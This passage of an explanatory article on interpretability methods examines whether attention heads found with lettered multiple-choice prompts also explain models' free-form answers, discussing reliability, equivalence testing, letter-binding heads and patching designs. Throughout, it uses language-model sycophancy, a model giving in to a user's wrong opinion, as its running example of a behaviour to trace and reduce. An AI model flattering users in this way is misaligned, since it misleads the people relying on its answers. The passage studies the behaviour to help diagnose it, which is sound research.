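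An intervention needs a control, such as removing ten random heads, because a badly damaged model may stop agreeing with users only because it no longer writes sensible text. An intervention can also change the behavior without identifying its main cause. Suppose that removing the ten heads lowers the share of sycophantic replies from 50% to 45%, while removing ten different heads would lower it to 20%. The original heads pass the intervention test but fail the ranking test. Similarly, adding a large enough steering vector to the residual stream may make a model flatter the user even if the model never uses that direction when it flatters people without steering.

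To compare rankings, researchers have to measure every head in both formats. Chen and colleagues ranked heads by patching them one at a time, then took the ten with the largest effects in layers 0 to 16 and the ten with the largest effects in layers 17 to 31. Researchers could make the same lists for another format and count the heads that appear on both, but the count would be hard to interpret without knowing how much such lists vary within one format.

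Searches for a circuit, the set of components and connections that a model uses for a task, can give quite different results even when the task stays the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeatedly drew new samples from the same data and searched for the circuit again. The average overlap was 0.56 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If multiple-choice and free-form prompts produced circuits with an overlap of 0.5, much of the apparent difference could therefore be noise.

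Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits, so a change of wording alone can change the circuit. Researchers should therefore compare two lettered templates with each other before they attribute a difference between lettered and free-form circuits to the format. If the two lettered circuits differ just as much from each other, the difference between formats is not evidence of an effect specific to free-form answers.

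### A matrix for attention heads

Campbell and Fiske's matrix can be adapted to networks by replacing school subjects with behaviours and students with attention heads. In a hypothetical model with 32 layers of 32 heads, researchers would remove each of the 1,024 heads in turn and measure how much less sycophantic the model becomes, once with lettered prompts and once with free-form ones. They would do the same for refusal, the tendency to decline requests. Each head would then have four scores, and the matrix would show how these scores correlate across the heads.

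To estimate reliability, the researchers randomly split each set of prompts in half, measure every head's effect in both halves, and correlate the results. This underestimates the reliability of the full set, since each half contains less data. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for that:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If the two halves correlate at 0.68 for lettered prompts and 0.47 for free-form prompts, the reliabilities are about 0.81 and 0.64. Free-form measurements might well be noisier, because the model can write many different replies to the same prompt and the judge may score them inconsistently. The matrix below gives the reliabilities in parentheses.

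| | Sycophancy, lettered | Refusal, lettered | Sycophancy, free-form | Refusal, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, lettered | (0.81) | | | |
| Refusal, lettered | 0.45 | (0.81) | | |
| Sycophancy, free-form | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.64) | |
| Refusal, free-form | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | (0.64) |

The heads' effects on sycophancy correlate at 0.60 across formats. Spearman's correction for unreliability raises this to 0.60 / sqrt(0.64 × 0.81), or about 0.83, where 0.64 and 0.81 are the reliabilities of the effects measured in the two formats. Largely the same heads therefore matter for sycophancy in both formats, and noise explains much of the apparent disagreement.

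A head's effect on refusal in the lettered format correlates more strongly with its effect on sycophancy in the same format (0.45, or 0.56 after correction) than with its effect on refusal in free-form text (0.30, or 0.42 after correction). One possible explanation is that some heads help the model handle lettered options whatever the question is about.

The second behaviour, refusal, also makes the sycophancy result more convincing, because lettered sycophancy and free-form refusal correlate at only 0.20 in the matrix. If the two sycophancy columns correlated strongly only because removing a few heads disrupted everything the model does, lettered sycophancy and free-form refusal would correlate strongly too.

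Unlike a correlation across students, these figures describe the inside of a single network. But if most heads have almost no effect, a few heads with large effects can determine the correlation. Researchers should plot the data and check whether the correlation holds without the most influential heads.

### How close is close enough?

If every head had exactly one tenth as much effect in free-form text, the correlation between formats would still be 1, but removing the heads would reduce a chatbot's sycophancy much less than the multiple-choice results suggest. To compare the sizes of effects, researchers need the same scale in both formats, such as the percentage of answers that are sycophantic. They can't directly compare a change in logit difference with a change in a judge's rating on a 1-to-10 scale.

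It is a common mistake to conclude that two effects are the same because a test found no significant difference between them. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. Stevens and Clauser report a p-value of 0.996 for the difference between their same-skill and different-skill correlations across formats, but this doesn't mean that the correlations have a 99.6% chance of being equal.

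A small study can easily miss a large difference. Suppose that removing the ten heads reduces sycophantic answers by 20 percentage points with lettered prompts and 14 points with free-form ones. If the 6-point difference has a standard error of 5, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 16. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant. But the free-form effect could also be 16 points smaller than the lettered one, in which case removing the heads would barely help with free-form prompts.

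An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effects in the two formats differ by enough to matter, and the researcher needs evidence to reject it. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference too small to matter. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. The usual procedure has two one-sided tests, one of whether the free-form effect is weaker than the multiple-choice effect by 5 points or more, and one of whether it is stronger by 5 points or more. If the data reject both possibilities at the 5% level, the researcher can call the effects equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5 points.

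| Difference in effect | Standard error | 90% confidence interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 5 | −2.2 to 14.2 | No | No |
| 2 points | 1.5 | −0.5 to 4.5 | No | Yes |
| 2 points | 0.8 | 0.7 to 3.3 | Yes | Yes |

The first result is inconclusive. Reducing the standard error from 5 to 1.5 would take about eleven times as many questions, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. In the third row, the study is precise enough to show both that there is a real difference and that it is smaller than the margin.

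The margin should depend on what the researcher wants to do with the finding. A margin of five points may be acceptable for a general account of sycophancy but far too wide for a safety measure that has to work almost every time. Researchers should choose the margin before they see the results, because almost any two effects would count as equivalent if the margin were wide enough.

### Predicting individual answers

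An intervention can have the same average effect in both formats and still affect different questions in each. Suppose that removing the heads stops the model from giving in to the user on 20 of 100 questions in each format. If the heads do the same job in both, those should mostly be the same 20 questions. If only four questions are on both lists, that is the overlap expected by chance, and the matching averages are misleading evidence of a shared mechanism.

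A stricter version of this test uses new questions. Before the model writes its free-form answers, researchers measure the heads' activity on lettered prompts and use it to predict which answers will be sycophantic. These predictions should also be more accurate than ones based only on the model's lettered answers. A model that gives a sycophantic answer to a lettered question may be more likely to do the same in free-form text for many reasons, such as being unable to answer the question reliably, so its lettered answers may predict its free-form ones without any information about the heads.

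Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, show that an account of a mechanism can predict familiar cases almost perfectly and fail on new ones. They trained small networks to close brackets in the right order, then simplified the part of the attention mechanism that finds the matching bracket by reducing it to as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns seen in training, the simplified version made nearly all the same predictions as the original. On new patterns it often went wrong, although the original still got almost everything right. Another simplification, which made the network attend to only one earlier bracket at a time, did slightly better than the original when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, so someone who relied on it would have overestimated the real network.

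## Do language models give the same answers in both formats?

If a model picks the letter for Rome but answers "Athens" in its own words, an account of how it picks the letter can't fully explain what it writes. Such mismatches are easiest to count on knowledge and reasoning questions, because most have a right answer that a scorer can look for in both formats.

### The most probable letter and the written answer

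A model's multiple-choice answer can differ from the answer it writes out, even when the options stay in the prompt. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models questions with lettered options and recorded two answers to each. The first was the letter with the highest probability as the first token of the reply, which is the usual way to score such tests. The second was the option the model chose in its full written reply, as identified by a classifier.

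On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in many subjects, the two answers differed on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2 chat model. For the same Llama model, they differed on 66.2% of questions from American opinion surveys.

One reason the answers differ is that chat models often start with a phrase such as "Sure", so the scorer compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at a position where the model is about to write something else. Another reason is refusal. The small Llama model refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, but the scorer still found a most probable letter for each one.

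Average scores can hide these differences. Mixtral got 66.3% of MMLU questions right in its written replies and 65.9% when scored by first letter, even though the two answers differed on 9% of questions. Changes from right to wrong must have nearly cancelled out changes from wrong to right, and some answers may have changed from one wrong option to another. The small Llama model scored higher in its written replies, with 41.0% against 34.9%.

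Telling the models to start with a letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six, but didn't remove it. Showing them a sample question with the placeholder "Answer: C" often increased it. With that sample in the prompt, C was the most probable first letter for the largest Llama model about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, describe the two ways of scoring as questions about two different events. If x is the prompt and A is the set of option letters, immediate scoring gives:

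answer_immediate = argmax over a in A of p(a | x)

The term "argmax" means the choice that makes the expression after it as large as possible. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the answer is:

answer_free = Extract( argmax over y_1, …, y_T of Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)) )

Here y_1 to y_T are the tokens of a complete reply, the sum is its log probability, and Extract finds the answer in the reply. Software usually builds the reply one token at a time instead of comparing all possible replies.

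Suppose a model's first token is "Let" with a probability of 97%, "A" with 2% and "B" with 1%. Immediate scoring compares only the answer letters, so it gives A. But the model may start with "Let", work through the problem and answer B. This mismatch doesn't show that the model changed its answer, because the 2% and 1% describe replies that begin with a letter, which it gives only 3% of the time.

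Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, on 4,241 school science questions. When the prompt ended after the options, the most probable letter was right 80.76% of the time. When they added "Let me think step by step." and scored the letters at the next position, before the model had written any reasoning, accuracy fell to 45.48%. Even when they shuffled the contents of the options, the most probable letter was the first one 93.54% of the time. When they let the model finish reasoning before answering, it got 75.24% right.

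The network still encoded information about the right answer. A linear probe trained on activations at the position where the letter logits had failed picked the correct option 78.94% of the time. The model may not use that information, but the choice of readout still matters for research on mechanisms, because someone who traced the letter logits in this experiment would mostly learn why the model defaults to the first option.

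The effect on accuracy depends on the prompt and the dataset. Ending the prompt with "Reasoning:" lowered the model's accuracy by only 3.6 points, and on another set of questions the step-by-step sentence raised accuracy from 93.31% to 99.11%.

No one seems to have repeated the measurements from *My Answer is C* on the leading models of 2026. Outsiders often can't, because companies don't always reveal their models' token probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of whether models understand the morals of fables, lists Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and o3-mini among the models whose probabilities aren't available.

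Indirect evidence suggests that the first token is still a poor guide. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned off the reasoning mode of several recent models and counted how often the models gave an answer with no other text. On MMLU, Qwen3-32B did so for 95.5% of humanities questions but only 36.4% of science and mathematics questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for at most 2.2% of questions in any of the three subject areas reported.

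The first word of a free reply may also have little to do with whether the answer is right. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 gave 99.5% of the probability to a single opening token on school mathematics problems. Forcing it to start with a less likely token hardly changed how often it solved them.

### Options that give the answer away

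Options can help a model the same way they help students. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues measured how much the options alone reveal about the answer. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on new items.

Without seeing the questions, the small model got 39% right on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra wrong answers, which may make them easier to recognise. The model also got 83% right on the second version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with two options per question.

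These results only show what a model could do with the options. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got just 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can see the question may not use such hints. Still, a component that raises the logit of the right letter may be detecting that one option looks different from the others, rather than carrying knowledge about the subject. Researchers could easily check this by running the same prompts with the question removed.

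Removing the options stops a model from using them, but its free answers then need grading. Chandak and colleagues tested how well answer matching grades such answers, using difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions whose answers a program can check. They measured how closely several scoring methods agreed with the program's grade for each free answer from Qwen2.5-7B, using Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

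| Scoring method | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| A small model matches the free answer to the reference | 0.97 |
| A large model judges the free answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| The tested model picks from a list of options | 0.26 |
| The scorer picks the most probable option text, with no list in the prompt | 0.07 |

For ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the disagreements were problems the model got right with options but wrong without them. When the model judged each option separately, its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But agreement was only 0.43, so the model often got different problems right under the two methods.

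The last row covers a method that removes the letters from the prompt and scores the text of each option instead. In this experiment, its results were almost unrelated to whether the model could write the right answer, even though the method looks more like free-form answering. One likely reason is that the model gets no chance to work through the problem.

Many multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of these statements is true?", don't make sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues had people check questions from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They kept only those that were specific enough to answer without options and had only one right answer. This removed more than half the questions and left a larger share of science and technical ones. On the remaining questions, answer matching agreed with human graders about as well as the graders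 agreed with each other.

Scores on the remaining GPQA-Diamond questions were more than 20% lower without answer options, and the best model tested got 60%. Guessing accounts for some of the difference, as it does for students.

### The same questions with and without options

A drop in the average score wouldn't matter much for the study of mechanisms if models still did well and badly on the same questions. *LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats question by question. Models answered each of 1,080 questions in both formats, about recordings between ten minutes and more than two hours long. Other language models scored the free-form answers from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria.

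Across five commercial models, free-form answers scored an average of 0.54 on questions the model had answered correctly in multiple-choice format and 0.34 on those it had answered incorrectly. A correct multiple-choice answer only weakly predicted a good free-form answer (AUROC 0.65).

Huang and colleagues also counted the clear cases, treating a free answer as a pass if it scored at least 0.8 and as a failure if it scored at most 0.2. This left out about 39% of results. The percentages below are shares of all results, including those left out.

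| | Free answer passes | Free answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right on multiple choice | 21% | 19% |
| Wrong on multiple choice | 6% | 15% |

The two formats agree in 59% of the clear cases, compared with the 48% expected if success in one were unrelated to success in the other. When the multiple-choice answer was right, the free-form answer failed almost as often as it succeeded.

Some of this disagreement comes from grading and guessing rather than from removing the options. The grading criteria often include supporting details and when something happened, so a free answer can contain the main fact and still get a middling score. Lucky guesses on the multiple-choice version also bring the AUROC closer to 0.5.

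The individual questions are more informative than the average. One asked when the first customer starts speaking in a ten-minute recording. All five models picked the correct time, 08:12, from four options, but none gave it without the options. Two of them quoted the customer's opening sentence but put it at the wrong time. These two had found the right moment but couldn't say when it occurred without the list of times.

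On a question about the sound of a recording, all five models gave the correct answer, a quiet studio, in both formats. On a question that asked for a summary, all five answered correctly in free-form text, but four then chose a more dramatic wrong option from the list. So a list of options can also lead a model to a wrong answer when it can answer correctly without one.

The format can also change how models rank. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) ranked seven models that answer questions about images, once with answer options and once without. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.67 on one dataset, 0.52 on another and 0.09 on a third.

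But some of these differences may come from the layout of the multiple-choice prompt rather than from the switch to free-form answers. Rosenthal and colleagues also tried 48 layouts, with changes such as replacing "A." with "(a)" or separating the options with commas. On the dataset with a tau of 0.09, changing the layout alone could move one model from second-last place to first. We shouldn't expect a multiple-choice ranking that changes this much with layout to match a free-form ranking very closely.

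### Does the format change the reasoning?

A model can reach the same answer in different ways, and many models now write out some of their reasoning. Chandak and colleagues noticed that the models they tested wrote longer replies when given options. The models typically started by trying to solve the problem as they would without options. If their result wasn't on the list, they tried again or went through the options one by one. This suggests that the process can start the same way in both formats and differ later.

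Lei and colleagues tested the effect of format more directly by rewriting questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro in two ways. One version included a proposed answer to classify as correct or incorrect, and the other had no options. They gave the original multiple-choice questions and both rewritten versions to Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off, then used GPT-5.5 to check whether each reply contained an explicit reasoning step, such as a calculation.

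| | Yes or no | Multiple choice | No options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 78.9% | 77.8% | 52.6% |
| Replies with visible reasoning | 36.9% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| Replies with only the answer | 62.5% | 10.5% | 0% |

The yes-or-no version differed greatly from the other two in how often the model reasoned visibly. Removing the options from a multiple-choice question made the model reason visibly only slightly more often, although it got far fewer questions right. This may be because the model does much the same calculation with or without the options, and uses them to catch its mistakes when they are there. The experiment can't confirm this, because it covers a single model and the judge recorded only whether there was any reasoning, not what kind.

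Lei and colleagues also forced four models to answer immediately by starting their replies with "The answer is" and an opening bracket. Accuracy fell from 77.7% to 59.9% on multiple-choice tests and from 83.8% to 32.8% on mathematics problems without options. The comparison is rough because the two sets had different questions, but it suggests that an immediate answer is a much worse substitute for a normal reply when there are no options. Researchers who shorten free-form answers to one token to make them easier to study may be removing most of the process they want to explain.

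Format can also affect how a model learns to reason. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100,000 mathematics problems, one on the original free-form problems and another on a five-option multiple-choice version. To see how much the subject mattered, they also compared multiple-choice training on mathematics with the same format on general knowledge.

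They sorted the models' reasoning by strategy and measured the differences with Cohen's d, for which 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. The effect of the training format reached 1.5, while the effect of the subject stayed below 0.2. The model trained with options tended to consider several approaches early on. The one trained without them usually followed a single approach and kept checking it, and it wrote "wait" an average of 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 for the model trained with options.

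Lee and colleagues changed the format of the training data. Their results suggest that a mechanism found in a model trained mostly on multiple-choice problems might be missing from one trained on free-form problems, even if both are tested in the same way. The results don't show what happens when someone removes the options from a trained model's prompt.

None of these experiments examines the network's internals. A model may do part of its work without writing it down, and Lei and colleagues explicitly limit their conclusions to the visible text.

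### People and models on the same puzzles

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave people and models the same kind of puzzle in both formats. They adapted Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which one cell of a 3×3 grid is missing. In their text version, each cell contains a short string of characters, and the strings follow rules such as getting longer along each row or containing only digits. The person or model either picks the missing string from eight options or writes one that follows the rules.

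Nine people took part, with 15 puzzles in each format. On average, they got 43.0% right with answer options and 44.4% without, though some did better with options and others without. The models answered 200 puzzles, and the format seemed to matter more for some models.

| | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Nine people | 43.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
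| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to format is more a property of the models than of the task, but they tested only nine people, which is too few to support that. With 15 puzzles per person in each format, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 6 percentage points from chance alone. Even if people were really 10 points better in one format, this study might not have detected it.

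The drops for Claude and Grok are too large to be chance alone, but Haznitrama and colleagues turned off reasoning for those two models on these puzzles because the models used up their output limits. In a separate comparison of four models, turning reasoning off clearly improved scores with options and had mixed effects without them. Turning it off may therefore explain part of the drops for Claude and Grok, because it favored multiple choice. GPT-5, with reasoning on, did slightly better without options, though its gain of 6.5 points could be chance.

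## Which parts of the network exist to handle lettered options?

A model can have learned that the Colosseum is in Rome and still pick the wrong letter. Lieberum and colleagues scored three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU, both by letter and by the text of the answer. The 7-billion-parameter model got 26% by letter, hardly better than guessing, and 32% by text. The 70-billion-parameter model got 68% by letter and 65% by text. The smaller models also did no better than chance on questions that need no knowledge, where the model only has to find the option that matches a given word.

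Matching an answer to its letter therefore seems to be a separate skill, one a model doesn't need when it writes "Rome" in free-form text. When researchers trace which parts of a network produce a lettered answer, some of the parts they find may be involved only because the answer is a letter.

### From the right answer to its letter

Suppose the prompt asks which city the Colosseum is in and lists (A) Paris, (B) Rome, (C) Athens and (D) Madrid on separate lines. At each position, a language model can use only the text up to that point, so the residual stream at the letter B can't contain information from the word "Rome", which comes after it. At the end of the line, the residual stream can contain both the letter and the city, along with a sign that this option fits the question.

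Attention heads then have to copy this information to the last token of the prompt. A head computes a query at the current position and compares it with a key at each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that position and the more information it copies from there. To understand a head, researchers need to know both where it attends and what it copies.

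Roughly, the model identifies Rome as the answer, finds Rome's position in the list, links that position to the letter B (symbol binding) and raises the logit of B. These steps can overlap, and models differ in how they carry them out.

### Correct letter heads

Lieberum and colleagues looked for the components that raise the right letter's logit in the largest Chinchilla model. They measured how much each component added to that logit, compared with its average contribution to the four letters, using six MMLU subjects in which the model did well. They found that 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 feed-forward blocks) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. When they replaced the activations of all 45 at once with those from a prompt with a different right answer, the model mostly switched to that prompt's letter.

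The attention heads can be sorted into four groups by where they attend from the last token. The first group attends about equally to all four letters, and the second mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right. The third attends to the last few tokens and may amplify a signal that is already there. The fourth group, the correct letter heads, attends to the letter of the right option and copies it to the output. This group includes the head with the largest direct contribution.

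But the residual stream at that letter can't show that its option is right, because the option's text comes later. Lieberum and colleagues traced much of the missing information to earlier heads that they call content gatherers. These attend to the end of the right option's text and bring information to the last token, where it shapes the queries of the correct letter heads. Patching one content gatherer, head 18 in layer 24, has a large effect, but the head contributes little to the letter directly, so measuring only direct contributions would have made it look unimportant.

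The correct-letter heads seem to select an option by something like its position in the list, such as "second item". Lieberum and colleagues compressed the relevant part of the queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads any worse at finding the right letter. In this space, the four letters' keys lie roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the corner for the right answer.

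If the heads track only position in the list, they should work equally well with other labels. Changing the punctuation between the options made little difference. But the compressed signal recovered only a third to a half of the loss (a measure based on the probability of the right label) when the labels were random capital letters such as O, E, B and P. The signal therefore partly reflects position and is partly specific to A, B, C and D. When the labels were the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the heads put almost no attention on the numbers.

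Rosenthal and colleagues found a similar mixture in a Qwen model that reads images. With every set of labels the researchers tried, the same four heads ranked among the ten most focused on a single label, but the strength of that focus varied from set to set.

Lieberum and colleagues warn that their account applies only to the kind of prompt they tested, since a head can do different things in different contexts. But they found largely the same components involved in their word-matching questions, which suggests that the heads handle lettered questions in general, not just MMLU. They have no evidence on what the heads do in ordinary text.

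### The colours task

Wiegreffe and colleagues added four lettered colours to the corn question described earlier, making it a test of symbol binding called the colours task. Every model they tested could write the right colour without the options, so mistakes on the lettered version come from the format, not from a lack of knowledge.

The skill can appear quite suddenly in training. Olmo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went from near chance to nearly 100% on the colours task between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, though it still did poorly on harder multiple-choice questions.

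Wiegreffe and colleagues ran their main experiments on Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They took two versions of a question, with the right option in different places, and patched the residual stream at the last token from one version into the other. In Olmo, patching before about layer 22 left the answer unchanged, and patching layer 24 switched it to the other version's letter. A single attention head in that layer caused the switch.

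The logit lens showed the answer appearing in later layers. In Olmo, the logit of the right letter rose most at layers 26 and 29, out of 32. So the network had already selected an option at layer 24, but it took a few more layers to turn that choice into a high score for a letter. The feed-forward blocks in these layers raised the logits of all four letters about equally, while a few attention heads favoured the right one.

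Unusual labels made the later stage easier to see. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. They switched to the real labels only at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. Someone who examined only the earlier layers might have concluded that Olmo would answer B.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also patched from a prompt with the labels A to D into one with the labels 1 to 4, keeping the correct option in the same position. The important layer in Olmo was now 29, whereas it had been 24 when the correct option moved. They suggest that layer 24 carries the correct option's position and layer 29 carries its label.

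The main results held on two harder sets of questions, MMLU and HellaSwag, which asks how a passage continues. The important layers were mostly the same across all three tasks, although the tasks required very different knowledge. This makes it more likely that the layers handle the multiple-choice format. It also means that a researcher testing a model on science questions could find these same layers and wrongly conclude that they are where the model reasons about science.

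### Heads with a wider job

Newer work suggests that a head can select lettered answers without existing for that purpose. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. They broke the activations down into features, which are directions that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. A small set of heads attends to the text of the right option because a "correct answer" feature is active there. Weakening this feature on 1945 and adding it to a wrong year could change which letter the model chose.

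These heads attend to the option's text, while Chinchilla's correct letter heads attend to the letter itself. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) describes another variation, in which heads pick a label by the meaning of its option rather than its position in the list.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, re-examined one of the Claude heads on a broad sample of text. None of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head also located relevant material in dialogues and sentiment classification, and copied information from it in the same way. The researchers now describe the head as helping the model repeat something from earlier in the text by identifying what the model is about to mention.

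Such a head could well be active when a model writes a free-form answer, particularly if the user has already mentioned the answer. But Luger and colleagues examined only a few examples and aren't sure that the head does just one job. In the same model, they found another head that measures the width of a line, connects the two halves of years such as 1776 and joins the pieces of long words. If they had studied that head only on line breaks, they would have learned little about its effect on a history essay.

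Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found heads in four model families that attend to the end of each option's text and copy the identity of the option they attend to most. They consider these "decision heads" closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct letter heads. They used misleading prompts to find the heads, then tested them on questions where extra evidence makes a different answer correct. In Llama 3 8B, the same head ranked first out of 1,024. Patching its output from the prompt with the evidence into the prompt without the evidence changed the answer to the correct one in 44.6% of 500 cases.

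The decision heads are therefore useful for more than one kind of lettered question. They still need a list of options to attend to, and Sun and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the same circuit operates in free-form text.

Models also need binding in ordinary text. A model that reads "Ann ordered tea and Bob ordered coffee" has to keep track of who ordered what. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tested this ability by presenting sequences of paired items and asking for the partner of one item. One group of heads represented which pair the item belonged to, regardless of the words in it. A second group, which retrieves the partner, also represented the particular words. A model may use the same kind of process to link Rome to B, although the experiment doesn't show that it uses the same heads.

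Finding the relevant option and keeping track of pairs are useful in many other kinds of text, so the step most specific to lettered questions is probably the last one, where the network turns a choice into a letter.

### What a letter-only score rewards

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, that "the metric defines the task". If the metric is the logit of a letter, the task is to produce that letter, and every component that helps produce it will look important.

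In a hypothetical model, three heads bring information to the last token. The answer head carries "Rome", the position head carries "second option" and the letter head carries "B". A researcher patches in each head's output from a prompt that asks about the Eiffel Tower, with the same four options, and measures how far the model's score shifts from B to A. The effects are 0.3 for the answer head, 0.5 for the position head and 0.7 for the letter head. The letter head has the largest effect because it acts on the score directly, while the answer head acts through the other two heads.

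The ranking is correct for this prompt. But if the researcher deletes the options and the model has to write "Rome", it no longer has to find the second option or produce a letter, so the head that ranked last is now the most likely to matter.

The choice of prompts can make this worse. In a common design, both prompts ask the same question but list the right option in a different place. The answer head then carries "Rome" in both runs, so patching it has no effect, and the researcher may never find the head.

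Researchers can separate these jobs by changing the text and the labels independently. The table shows what would happen in the imaginary model. The original prompt always asks about the Colosseum, with Paris as (A) and Rome as (B). The researcher patches in one head's output from a second prompt.

| How the second prompt differs | Answer head changes the letter? | Position head changes the letter? | Letter head changes the letter? |
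|---|---|---|---|
| It asks about the Eiffel Tower | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris and Rome trade places, but the labels stay in order | No | Yes | Yes |
| The labels A and B trade places, but the text stays in order | No | No | Yes |
| It asks about the Eiffel Tower, and the labels A and B trade places | Yes | Yes | No |

The third row shows a label swap. Rome is still the right answer and still second in the list, but its label is now A. Only the letter head carries something different, so only it can change the model's answer. Chen and colleagues compare this kind of swap with a second patching experiment to separate the heads that carry a user's opinion from those that retrieve the answer.

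The fourth row is a check in the other direction, because only a head that carries more than a letter can change the answer. The right answer to the second prompt is Paris, labelled B. Patching the letter head carries over a B, which the model would have given anyway. Patching either of the other heads makes the model choose Paris, which is labelled A in the original prompt.

Mueller and colleagues used the same logic on an expanded version of the colours task. They proposed that a model first computes the position of the right option and then looks up its label. Suppose the right option is fourth in one prompt, with the label D, and first in another, with the label Q. If a patch from the second prompt into the first transfers the position, the model should answer A, the label of the first option in the patched prompt. If it transfers the label, the model should answer Q.

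The most successful method in the original benchmark learns which directions in the residual stream to patch. Patching the position in each model's best layer gave the predicted answer in 93% of cases for Gemma 2 2B, 91% for Llama 3.1 8B and 100% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. On easy science questions, the figures were 88% for Gemma and 84% for Llama. This is good evidence that models represent the position separately from the letter. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods did substantially better in a later competition based on the benchmark. However, a more flexible method can also find a pattern that the model doesn't normally rely on.

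Label swaps can also be used to test probes. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* trained probes on science questions to identify the winning option, then shuffled the labels without reordering the text or retraining the probes. In the middle layers, just after the last option, the probes could still predict the winner's position but no longer its letter. Near the point where the model gives its answer, they could predict the letter but not the position. Although the position signal was readable early, patching it along the probes' directions had almost no effect until the final bracket. To rule out help from memorised facts, the study also used a version of the colours task about "this object" instead of a banana or a box.

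Even with a label swap, a letter-only score can mislead. The same study trained another probe to detect whether an option is correct, and copied that signal between two prompts in which the correct option has different labels. In Llama 3.2 3B, copying the signal to the option with the same letter recovered 87% of the effect on the original letter's logit, while copying it to the option with the same text recovered none. The study takes this as evidence that the signal is tied to the letter.

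A simpler explanation for this pattern is that the signal only marks an option as right and carries no information about letters. Suppose Rome is B in the first prompt and A in the second. Copying Rome's mark from the first prompt onto Rome in the second would change nothing, because Rome is already marked as right, and the model would still answer A. Copying the mark onto the option labelled B would make the model answer B. The score counts only the second result as a success, because it measures the logit of B, the first prompt's letter.

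A label swap also can't show that a head matters in free-form text. It rules out heads that carry only the letter, but the position head passes the fourth-row check even though it has no function without a list of options. To find out whether the answer head helps the model write "Rome", a researcher has to remove the options, patch the head again and score the word instead of the letter.

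## Do the attention heads behind sycophancy carry over to free-form answers?

Chen and colleagues ran a test that can distinguish answer heads from letter heads. They found attention heads that carry a user's wrong opinion on questions with lettered options, then removed the options and measured the same heads again. They studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B. Most of the figures below are for Llama.

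### Three versions of one question

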